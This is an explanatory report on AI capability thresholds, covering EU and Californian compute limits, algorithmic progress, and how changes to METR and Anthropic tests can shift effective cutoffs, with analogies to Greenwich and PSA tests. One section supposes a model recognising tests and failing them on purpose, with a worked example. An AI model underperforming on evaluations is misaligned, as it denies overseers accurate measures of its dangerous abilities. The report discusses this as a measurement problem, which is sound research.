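The number of operations is used to estimate a model's ability, with 10²⁵ as the cutoff. The underlying threshold is the ability of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), that level is not fixed and should change as capabilities increase.

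### Two ways to estimate the count

The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They give developers two methods. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the top speed of a chip and U the share of that speed it achieves in practice. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Such a cluster would pass 10²⁵ operations in about 18 days at 40 per cent of top speed, or about 35 days at 20 per cent.

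The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how the parameters should change. One of the Commission's example models has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10²² operations.

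Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The same model could therefore be estimated at 8 × 10²⁴ operations by one method and 1.1 × 10²⁵ by the other. They recommended that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean. The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent.

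Even a single operation can be hard to define. The Commission counts all operations equally, however precise the numbers are. This is reasonable for the usual formats because halving the precision makes little difference to what a model learns from the same number of operations. But some experimental networks replace multiplication with much simpler steps. Based on energy use, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for these networks. A run that would otherwise count as 10²⁵ operations would then count as 2.7 × 10²³.

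### What counts as training

The Commission's general rule is to count all computing power that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it makes exceptions. Several of its rules concern synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Later training by the same developer | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is public |
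| Training models whose weights go into the new one | Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something |

When a model learns from its own attempts, generating the data can take most of the computing power. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search for each move took 5.4 × 10¹³ operations and the training on that move took 10¹¹, so counting only the training would have missed more than 99 per cent of the operations.

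They would count that search because the program generated the moves for its own training. But they would leave out synthetic data that could train other models just as well, although they acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists it among the things to count.

An imaginary model shows how much this can matter. It has 200 billion parameters and trains on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Some of those tokens came from another model with 500 billion parameters, which wrote 6 trillion tokens, of which the developer kept the best tenth. Writing takes only the first two operations per parameter, so generating the text took

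2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (6 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

| Counting rule | Training | Synthetic data | Total | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, data kept private | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | yes |
| Commission, data published | 6 × 10²⁴ | 0 | 6 × 10²⁴ | no |
| Erben and colleagues | 6 × 10²⁴ | 0 | 6 × 10²⁴ | no |
| Count only the samples kept | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²³ | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | no |

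The model is identical in every row. Under the Commission's rules, its developer could bring it below the threshold by publishing the synthetic text. The exception exists because nobody may be able to tell public synthetic data from other public data, but it makes the count depend on whether the text is published, which has no effect on the model's ability.

The total for a combined model also depends on the counting rule. If a developer builds one model out of ten that each took 10²⁵ operations, the Commission's rule gives a total of 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would normally count only the largest component, or 10²⁵, because combining models does not add their abilities together. They concede that a developer could exploit this approach to hide computing power.

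When another company modifies a model, the Commission treats it as the new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Important changes could fall below this threshold. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, spent about 20 per cent of the computing power for its R1 model on the later training that improved its reasoning. That is a quarter of the computing power used for the earlier training, so another company could have done the same work without becoming the provider.

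California's law adds the operations used to modify a model later to those used in its original training. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" among the later work that counts.

### The same count buys more ability

Suppose developers agreed on every counting rule and followed it exactly. The link between the count and a model's ability would still change, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing power. This is called algorithmic progress. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, an ability that once took C₀ operations will take, after t years,

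C(t) = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold a year. After three years at that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 3.7 × 10²³ (10²⁵ ÷ 27). Operations also get about 1.3 times cheaper each year, so the cost of reaching the same ability would fall about 59-fold over the three years.

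Meanwhile, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, or roughly quadrupled each year. The table starts with a largest run of 10²⁵ operations and applies both rates.

| Years later | Operations needed to match the original model | A new 10²⁵ model is as good as an original-year model with | Largest training run |
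|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 6.4 × 10²⁶ |

A fixed threshold therefore becomes more lenient in one way and stricter in another. After three years, a developer can stay below 10²⁵ operations with a model far more capable than any that existed when lawmakers chose the number. But the threshold also covers models trained with only a sixty-fourth of the computing power of the largest run, which are no longer among the most advanced. Someone worried about a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, would want a lower threshold, while someone trying to identify the leading models, as the EU AI Act does, would want a higher one.

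This is not strictly threshold drift, because nobody has changed the measuring procedure. Unlike the kilogram, which is defined by fixing a constant of nature, a computing-power threshold has no constant that relates the number of operations to a model's ability.

The yearly rate is also very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less computing power, a method it calls "quite unreliable", and found reductions of between 2-fold and 400-fold. The median was about tenfold a year, which would bring 10²⁵ operations down to 10²² in three years.

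*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold over a decade that earlier research had found. Averaged over ten years, that is 2.3-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 72 per cent of the gain came from a single change, the move from an older network design to the transformer, which underlies modern language models. A regulator who lowered the threshold by the same fraction every year would therefore probably be wrong in most years. The gains also depended on the size of the training run, so someone training a small model may benefit much less than the average suggests.

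AI could also speed up the search for better algorithms. If it doubled the pace, the yearly gain would rise from threefold to ninefold, and matching the original model after three years would take about 1.4 × 10²² operations.

### Computing power spent after training

A model also uses computing power each time it runs, and using more often improves its results. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that none of the European, American and British thresholds he examined covers this computing power. In his illustration, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that can reason for longer or try many times. The second model would be below both the European and Californian thresholds.

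Adding this computing power to the training total would not solve the problem. The imaginary model with 200 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations to process a token. Using 50 million tokens to attempt a hacking task, the larger budget in AISI's tests, would therefore take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one part in 500,000 of the European threshold. Those operations could greatly affect what the model achieves while barely changing the total. Counting the operations of all users would give a much larger number, but it would mostly measure how popular the model is.

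The operations a model performs to solve a problem don't count toward the training total when a user asks for the answer, but they do count when the developer generates the same answer for a private training set.

### The case for an early filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve closer scrutiny. It correlates with ability and risk, developers can quantify it early, and outsiders can check it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise treats a compute threshold as a trigger for reporting and evaluation.

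Early warning is probably the biggest advantage of a computing-power threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total number of operations before the main training run begins, and to notify it then if they expect to exceed the threshold. An ability test cannot give this warning because there is no model to test yet. An estimate also costs much less than a serious evaluation.

Errors in the count matter less if regulators use it only to choose which models to examine more closely. Most models are far enough from the line that an error of 30 per cent would not move them across it. The provider of a model just above the line can appeal, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. These defences would be much weaker if regulators took a low count as proof that a model was safe.

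The number may be open to dispute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that governments rely on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check. Wouter Seinen, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks it is unclear how the Commission plans to audit the calculations.

Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two estimates, seeking records from cloud providers, protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported computing power. In that last check, a developer with better algorithms would look the same as one that had under-reported. Still, a dispute over chips and running times should be easier to settle than one over whether a model could replace a junior researcher.

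### Who can change the number

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission can do this by delegated act, a kind of regulation it adopts itself but the European Parliament or the member states can block.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues noted that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while society's adaptation to AI and the limited number of models a regulator can assess are reasons to raise it. They recommended a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, with reviews twice a year, and thought thresholds worked best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

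France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not the criteria for designating models individually. This is awkward because the higher the threshold, the more the Commission must rely on designation to catch dangerous models below it.

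By April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed it within months. The EU amended other parts of its AI rules in July, and in September Ansari still listed 10²⁵ operations as the threshold in force.

The Commission has been quicker to change its own, lower threshold, which helps it decide whether a model is general-purpose. It raised this threshold from 10²² to 10²³ operations after a public consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission explained that the smaller models among its original examples were research projects, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

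California considered giving a regulator similar freedom. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a new state agency set the number from 2027, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the governor vetoed the bill. SB 53 puts 10²⁶ in the law itself, so changing the number takes another law. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that lawmakers may then need to legislate again.

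## Where the Greenwich comparison holds and where it fails

A legal limit stays at 10²⁵ operations while the ability it stands for changes. The Greenwich meridian moved but kept its name. The table compares these two cases with the other five.

| Case | What stayed fixed | What changed | Could anyone measure the shift? | Who made the change | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwich meridian | the name and, in 1984, the run of astronomical time | the telescope's position, later the whole method | yes, on the ground | Astronomers Royal, later the time bureau in Paris | maps, longitudes, clocks |
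| PSA blood test | the cutoff of 4.0 | the calibration | yes, by testing the same blood twice | WHO and manufacturers | who had a biopsy |
| METR's time horizon | the definition | tasks, software, later the calculation | partly, for 14 of 33 models | METR | forecasts, but no official cutoff |
| Anthropic's researcher threshold | the wording | the main evidence, from task scores to a staff survey | no | Anthropic | a written case that the model is safe |
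| Anthropic's doubling threshold | the general description | the conditions for meeting it, and the evidence | only in worked examples | Anthropic | outside review, possibly a delay |
| Test effort | model, tasks and cutoff | tokens, tools, attempts | yes, while the model is available | whoever runs the test | how a company classes a model |
| Computing-power limits | the number of operations | how much ability the operations buy | very roughly | researchers everywhere | legal duties |

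Only two of the seven cases, the PSA test and Anthropic's researcher threshold, clearly show threshold drift. METR's time horizon would be a third if a policy had attached a cutoff to it. Greenwich also had no level at which anyone had to act. Anthropic rewrote its doubling threshold openly, and nobody changed the procedure behind the computing-power limits. Extra test effort could shift almost any cutoff, but there is no clear example of it reversing a company's verdict by itself.

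### The comparison as an argument

Set out in steps, the comparison runs as follows:

1. The Greenwich meridian took effect only through an instrument, and it moved when astronomers put a new instrument somewhere else, although its name stayed the same.
2. An AI safety threshold takes effect only through a test.
3. Testers replace these tests often, usually without working out which new cutoff would match the old one.
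4. AI thresholds can therefore move while their wording stays the same, and people can measure and correct the movement, as surveyors did with the Greenwich lines.

Thresholds can move because two tests may give different scores at the same level of ability. This claim hardly needs the Greenwich comparison, and the PSA test is a better example because the shift affected patients. The claim that people can measure and correct the shift is stronger. It requires a measure common to the old and new tests, as distance on the ground is to the old and new meridians. Most objections to the comparison are objections to this second claim.

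### Different models, different shifts

A surveyor can convert any longitude from Bradley's line to Airy's with one correction, but METR's new task suite changed individual models' time horizons by different amounts, from −57 to +55 per cent. If it had multiplied them all by the same factor, the doubling time would have stayed the same, because a common factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time for models released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises annual growth from about 10-fold to about 17-fold.

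Physical instruments can disagree unevenly too. NYU's lecture notes *Inventing Temperature*, on a book by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, give the readings of three thermometers filled with different liquids and calibrated to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

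The table converts readings from one column to another, even though no single offset does. Anything that reads 50 on the mercury thermometer reads 26 on the water one, whatever is being measured. Greenwich had no single offset either. In 1984 each observatory's coordinates changed by a different amount, depending on the direction of gravity there.

So the uneven revisions do not prove that conversion is impossible. It would work if any two models with the same old time horizon also got the same new one. The seven models with published scores on both suites rank in the same order on both, so one could draw a rising curve through them and use it like the thermometer table, though seven models are weak evidence that the curve would fit others.

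METR's change of software is more discouraging. On the old tasks, it altered the time horizons of five models by −35, +5, −17, +34 and −7 per cent, in order from the weakest model to the strongest. A sensible conversion curve would not alternate between decreases and increases like this. Much of the variation is probably noise, but the two models for which METR found a significant difference, GPT-4o and o3, both come from OpenAI, and the other three come from Anthropic. The shift may therefore depend on how a company trained its model as well as on how capable the model is.

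PSA tests have a milder version of this problem, since a conversion formula that works well on average for a large group of men can be wrong for one of them. That is tolerable when planning a screening programme, but a safety policy is applied to one model at a time, so a conversion that is right on average is much less useful.

### One name for two procedures

The old and new suites may measure different things. The physicist Percy Bridgman would probably have thought so. In 1927 he argued that a concept means no more than the operations by which we measure it, a view known as operationalism. On this view, measuring length with a ruler and measuring it by timing a light signal are different operations, so strictly they yield different concepts. Eran Tal's *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (2013) calls them "length-1" and "length-2".

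Bridgman had practical reasons for worrying about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (Chang, 2009) recounts that he produced pressures nearly 100 times as high as anyone before him. Every known pressure gauge broke down, so he had to invent one new measure after another. His laboratory is a closer parallel to AI testing than Greenwich is, because he had to replace his instruments when what they measured exceeded their range, and astronomers never did.

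On a strict reading of Bridgman, METR's new tasks created a new concept. So did its corrected calculation of March 2026, because he counted "paper-and-pencil" operations among those that define a concept. METR would then have published three different quantities under the name "time horizon" within about a year. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that this view would split science into an endless number of concepts, when science aims for a simple and unified account.

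Bridgman allowed scientists to keep the old name if both procedures gave the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever both could be used. METR's revision nearly meets this condition, because most of the new estimates fall within the old intervals. But o3's old interval ran from 48 to 165 minutes, so even a very large shift could have stayed within it. Bridgman's condition is easier to meet when the measurements are less precise. BIPM could detect an error of 35 micrograms in its working standards only because its weighings were more precise than that.

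METR lists Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1 separately on its website, as Bridgman would have wanted. But its trend since 2019 combines the two, using 1.0 scores for the three oldest models. If those models' scores had fallen as much on the new suite as the scores of the two GPT-4 versions did, the trend would have been steeper.

### When nobody can repeat the old test

Anyone who doubts the distance between Bradley's telescope and Airy's can go to Greenwich and measure it. The Ordnance Survey confused the two meridians, and although nobody noticed for about a century, surveyors could still say exactly how large the error was. By contrast, METR could not retest some older models because companies had withdrawn them. A similar mistake about a model from 2025 might be impossible to correct by 2027.

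The contrast is real but easy to overstate. People have lost physical references too, and the observatory's guidebooks give different positions for the meridian in Flamsteed's day. AI models do not wear out, so a developer that keeps a model's weights can in principle run it again at any time. Testers can also give the old tasks to new models, but this works for only a few years. The strongest models pass almost all the old tasks and the weakest fail almost all the new ones, so a useful comparison needs models of intermediate ability.

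The eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood shows what can happen when two scales barely meet. No existing thermometer worked in his kilns, which were hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass. He noticed that clay shrank in great heat, assumed that the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature, and built a scale that started at red heat. According to Chang's entry, Wedgwood later converted this scale to Fahrenheit using the expansion of silver, which overlapped with the top of the mercury scale and the bottom of the clay one. By this conversion, his air furnace reached 21,877°F, about twice as hot as the surface of the Sun.

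Wedgwood compared the scales at one end and assumed a straight-line relationship for the rest. METR similarly relies on the assumed shape of its curve when it measures models that pass nearly all its tasks.

The chemist John Frederic Daniell found Wedgwood's error without a better thermometer. He pointed out that anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it turns bright red, but Wedgwood's figures put its melting point several times higher than red heat. Rough practical knowledge can expose a bad scale in AI too. Anthropic, for example, knew that its model had failed everyday research tasks.

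A thermometer maker who lost every old thermometer could also calibrate new ones with ice and boiling water. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) discusses such reference points as a model for AI scales. Human performance is the obvious candidate, and METR already uses it. But human performance varies far more than the melting point of ice, and the paper warns that even large international school tests underrepresent the world's population. If METR had to time its tasks again with different professionals, it could not expect the same numbers.

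### A zero cannot be wrong

Nineteenth-century ships used at least eleven prime meridians. A navigator who measured from Cadiz and had charts to match was no more likely to run aground than one who used Greenwich. Some prime meridians were less convenient than others, but none was incorrect. But an AI threshold is supposed to mark the level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, so the people who set it can put it in the wrong place.

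This difference gives testers a better reason to change a test than the astronomers had to change instruments, because a new threshold can be more correct than the old one, whereas a new Greenwich line could not. Suppose an old test triggers action at an ability of 60 and a new one at 40. If the danger begins at 45, the old test triggered action too late and the new one solves the problem. If the danger begins at 80, both tests trigger action early, and the switch only adds precautions that nobody needs yet. Judging the drift from a_P to a_Q therefore requires comparing both with a*, the ability at which the danger begins.

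Nobody can read a* off the test scores. Bridgman's theory doesn't help, because if a test defines the concept, it is automatically valid. Chang's entry credits the philosopher Donald Gillies with emphasising this objection. A company that defined dangerous ability as a score of 0.6 on its own test suite could never discover that it had chosen the wrong tasks.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that AI benchmarks differ from rulers because they measure abstract ideas indirectly. It borrows a framework from Wallach and colleagues that separates the vague idea people start with, a more exact version of it, the instrument, and the resulting measurements. For Anthropic's doubling threshold, the vague idea is AI research that escapes human control. The more exact version is a doubling in the pace of progress, the main public instrument is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and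 the measurement is 1.9. A narrower interval around 1.9 would not help if a doubling were the wrong thing to look for. *The Benchmark Trap* also argues that many benchmarks lack evidence that they measure what they are meant to, and cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in support.

Doctors can eventually check a PSA cutoff against deaths from cancer, but AI developers cannot wait for a catastrophe to learn where the danger began. They have to judge a measure by how closely it resembles what the threshold describes. That favours Anthropic's survey, because its question was close to the threshold's wording, although the answers were probably unreliable.

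Even with a perfect forecast of harm, somebody would have to decide how much risk to accept when setting the threshold. Tal doubts that researchers can settle measures of well-being by gradual refinement, as physicists did with temperature, because ethical considerations affect what such a measure should include. Ethical considerations also affect what counts as "significant" help with a weapon. When a new test moves the effective threshold, it changes how much risk a company accepts, even if the new test is better. In that respect, an AI threshold is much more like the PSA cutoff than the Greenwich line.

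### Definitions that move with the tests

Greenwich astronomers moved the instrument, whereas Anthropic changed both its evidence and its wording, which makes it harder to tell why a verdict has changed. But the definition of zero longitude also changed, and metrologists have redefined the kilogram.

Chang regards this as the normal way for measurement to improve and calls it epistemic iteration. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, explains the idea with the history of temperature. People began with the feeling of hot and cold. They noticed that liquids swell when things feel hotter, built devices to show this, and later added numbers. In time, people came to trust the instruments over the feeling that had inspired them. A cave feels warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermometer shows the opposite. People could trust the thermometer because it agreed with their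 senses most of the time and gave more consistent results when it did not. *Sensory Measurements* (2015), which Chang co-wrote, extends this account beyond physics to tests of people's sense of smell.

By this standard, METR's new suite is a fairly good successor to the old one. METR removed known scoring errors and got more precise estimates for the best models, and the models' ranking did not change. Anthropic's move from task scores to a survey looks worse. The surveys cleared two models that had scored above the cutoff on the main task suite, so agreement with the suite could not give the surveys credibility, as agreement with the senses had for the thermometer.

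The revisions to Anthropic's doubling threshold also partly fit Chang's pattern, since each version kept the general idea and tried to correct a fault in the last. But experimenters chose between thermometers after finding that some gave more reproducible results, whereas Anthropic's July revision dealt with a hypothetical case. Thinking through such a case can improve a definition, but it cannot show that the new definition is easier to measure. A month later, Anthropic still could not say with confidence whether it had crossed the threshold.

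Chang's account has another limitation for anyone concerned with safety. As Isaac describes it, Chang judges progress by standards internal to science, such as consistency and precision, and does not think this progress brings measurements closer to the truth. By those standards, a test could improve every year by becoming more consistent without getting better at detecting danger.

Isaac himself holds that measurements can reveal objective facts, and his main evidence is agreement between independent methods. Physicists calculated Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, from the random motion of tiny grains, the electric charge on oil drops and the blue of the sky. These methods rely on different theories, so their agreement is unlikely to be an artifact of any one theory. AI measures agree less well. Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon both show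 that progress accelerated in 2024, but the speed-up is more than twice as large on the index. The two measures probably reflect something real, but not yet anything as definite as a number of particles.

### Testers with something to gain

Placing the meridian six metres further west would not have forced anyone at the Royal Observatory to stop work. A company that tests its own AI model, however, may have to delay a release or pay for extra security because of the result, so it has a reason to prefer some tests to others.

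Such a preference matters most when tests change often. Suppose a threshold's test changes ten times, and each change moves the threshold up or down by about 10 per cent. If the direction is random, most of the changes cancel out, and the threshold typically ends up higher or lower by a factor of about 1.35. If all ten go the same way, the factor is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

This can happen without any dishonesty. If a company looks for flaws in a test only when the test flags a model, it will find the flaws that make its tests too strict and miss those that make them too lenient. The threshold would then gradually rise even if every correction were justified.

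The record so far is mixed. Anthropic's switch to a survey made its researcher threshold more lenient, but the company later announced that it had met the doubling threshold under stricter wording. OpenAI placed Astra in its highest category for cybersecurity partly because of very long and expensive test runs. These cases are too few to show a bias or rule one out. The PSA recalibration shows that a shift can do harm even without a self-interested tester.

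The objection does not refute the claim that thresholds can move. But Greenwich is a poor guide to how far or in which direction they will move, because nobody there had a reason to move the meridian one way rather than the other.

### Models that respond to the test

An AI model may recognise a test and do worse on purpose, whereas a star crosses the meridian at the same moment whether or not anyone is watching. The model's reaction makes measurement harder but not hopeless. Ordinary measurements can also disturb what they measure, as when a cold thermometer cools soup slightly, but a physicist can calculate the effect and correct the reading. Psychologists still test people, even though people can also hold back, as when a patient pretends not to smell something.

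Two tests are hard to compare when a model holds back on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* quotes a definition by Denny Borsboom, who works on psychological measurement, that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. If a model holds back when it detects signs that it is being tested, its score depends on those signs as well as its ability, and one test may contain more of them than the other.

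Suppose two tests are equally difficult, and a model would pass half the tasks on either if it always tried. It recognises that it is being tested in 40 per cent of attempts on the old test and 10 per cent on the new, more realistic one, and it deliberately fails those attempts. It therefore scores 30 per cent on the old test (0.6 × 50) and 45 per cent on the new one (0.9 × 50). A tester would naturally conclude that the new test was easier. Older models that never recognised either test would have scored the same on both, so a conversion based on them would have looked accurate, but it would be wrong for the new model.

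PSA laboratories do not have this problem, because the protein in a frozen sample does not react to being tested. For AI, a comparison of two tests using last year's models may not hold for this year's models, even if neither test changes.

### A theory of the shift

The 102-metre offset at Greenwich looked like a mistake until geodesists explained it. *Why the Greenwich meridian moved* appeared 31 years after the change, so their theory can be said to have predicted the distance only loosely. But the calculation starts from gravity and gives roughly the right distance, and the same theory explains why other observatories had different offsets.

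Tal distinguishes an instrument's indications, such as the position of a pointer, from the measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object being measured. People infer the outcome from the indications using a model of how the measurement works. In METR's case, the indications are passes and failures, and the outcome is a time horizon such as 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's March 2026 correction changed the time horizons but none of the passes or failures.

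On this view, the old and new time horizons may well measure the same quantity, if a good model of both procedures can explain why they differ. METR's statistical model does not explain the difference. In that model, a task's difficulty depends only on how long the task takes a human, so replacing some tasks with others should change the estimates only by chance. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. If so, human time does not capture everything that makes a task hard for AI.

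The time horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 fell to 0.65 and 0.42 times their old values, while those of the next four models, in order of their old time horizons, rose by factors of 1.07, 1.17, 1.29 and 1.55. This is what one would expect if the short tasks had become harder for their length and the long ones easier. If the new tasks were all easier than their lengths suggested, every time horizon would have risen by about the same factor. Claude Opus 4.5 does not fit this pattern, since its time horizon rose by a factor of only 1.11, although its old estimate was the least certain.

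That explanation is a guess made after seeing the results. Malys and his colleagues could check their explanation against the old coordinates of other observatories. To check this one, someone could predict how much another model's time horizon would change, then run that model on the new suite.

Psychologists already have a general theory of this kind. The Rasch model, which they use to calibrate questionnaires, relates a person's chance p of answering a question correctly to the person's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

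log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

METR's formula can be rewritten in nearly the same form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

The time horizon h replaces ability, and the human time t replaces difficulty. But psychologists estimate difficulty from the answers themselves, whereas METR gets it from human working times. Its results therefore depend on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI in a regular way, and Fithian found that this hardly holds between about 2 and 30 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) considers letting difficulty differ from human working time. The effect is unclear, but METR thinks it relatively unlikely to push the estimates outside their intervals. That would be reassuring for the long-run trend, but less so for a fixed cutoff, because the intervals are so wide.

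Even if a Rasch model fitted the results perfectly, it would not show what the test measures. A set of hacking tasks might fit because they all require patience with long instructions. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the existence of stable, hidden attributes in AI systems as a hypothesis. The systems may instead have many loosely related skills. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that some concepts, such as poverty, have too many aspects to fit on one scale without losing part of their meaning, and "dangerous ability" could easily be another such concept.

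When two procedures disagree, either at least one is inaccurate or they measure different things. At Greenwich, theory showed that the telescope and the satellites were both accurate but measured different things. Nobody can yet say which explanation applies to METR's two suites.

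## Changing a test while keeping the threshold in place

Exam boards change their questions regularly so that candidates cannot learn them in advance, and they have spent about a century working out how to keep a pass mark equally demanding when they do. Their basic method, overlap measurement, is to give the old and new tests to the same people, or put some of the same questions in both, and use the results to convert scores. Researchers did much the same with stored blood samples when the PSA scale changed.

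### How exam boards move a pass mark

Converting scores from one test to the scale of another is called linking. The strictest form, equating, should leave candidates with no reason to prefer one version of a test over another. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), a chapter in a standard handbook, traces equating to the First World War, when the US Army used several versions of its intelligence test for recruits to prevent cheating.

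Linear equating treats two scores as equivalent if they are equally far from the average, counted in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread):

y = μ_Y + (σ_Y ÷ σ_X) × (x − μ_X)

Here x is a score on the old test, y is the equivalent score on the new one, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the same candidates average 60 on the old test with a standard deviation of 10, and 54 on the new test with a standard deviation of 12. The old pass mark of 70 was one standard deviation above average, so the new pass mark should be 54 + 12, or 66. Pearson's *Formula for Equating* gives the same calculation for moving a cutoff to a new version of a test.

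Moses rules out regression for equating because a conversion has to give the original score when someone reverses it. A regression line gives the best guess of a candidate's new score from the old one, but regression multiplies the slope by the correlation between the tests, which pulls every prediction towards the average. With a correlation of 0.8, the pass mark would become 63.6. Converting 63.6 back with the regression line for the opposite direction gives 66.4 instead of the original 70.

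When different people take the two exams, the board needs questions common to both to tell a harder exam from a weaker class. Suppose last year's class averaged 60 on the old exam and this year's class averages 60 on the new one, with a standard deviation of 10 each time. Both exams included the same 20 questions, on which last year's class averaged 12 and this year's 14, with a standard deviation of 4. This year's class is half a standard deviation better, so it would have averaged about 65 on the old exam. Since it averaged 60 on the new exam, the new exam is about five points harder, and the pass mark should fall from 70 to 65.

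The usual advice is for two versions of a test to share at least 20 questions, or a fifth of the test, and for the shared questions to resemble the test as a whole. METR's two suites share 102 unchanged tasks, or 45 per cent of the new suite. That is well above the recommended minimum, although the new suite has a larger share of very long tasks.

AI testers also have an advantage over exam boards because a model can start each task afresh, while a person who sits two long exams gets tired and learns from the first. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses this advantage to link sets of questions by giving all of them to the same models.

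### A 120-minute cutoff on METR's new suite

The seven models with published time horizons on both of METR's suites are enough to try this out. METR has not published a conversion, so the line below is only an illustration. It uses logarithms, because time horizons grow by multiplication, and an ordinary least-squares fit gives

log(new) = 1.261 × log(old) − 1.062

with natural logarithms and times in minutes. The same line can be written as

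new = 0.346 × old^1.261

An old cutoff of 120 minutes becomes about 145 minutes. The table compares the line with the values that METR measured.

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite, from the line | New suite, measured | Measured compared with line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 | +21% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 | −30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 55 | 60 | +8% |
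| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 95 | 101 | +6% |
| o3 | 94 | 106 | 121 | +14% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 173 | 214 | +24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 439 | 320 | −27% |

With the cutoff at 145 minutes, o3, at 121 minutes, is still below it, and all seven models stay on the same side as before. On the same line, a five-minute cutoff becomes about 2.6 minutes, so both versions of GPT-4 stay above it.

This is a regression line, which Moses would not accept for equating, but the choice makes almost no difference here because the correlation between the logarithms is 0.99. The equating formula gives 146 minutes.

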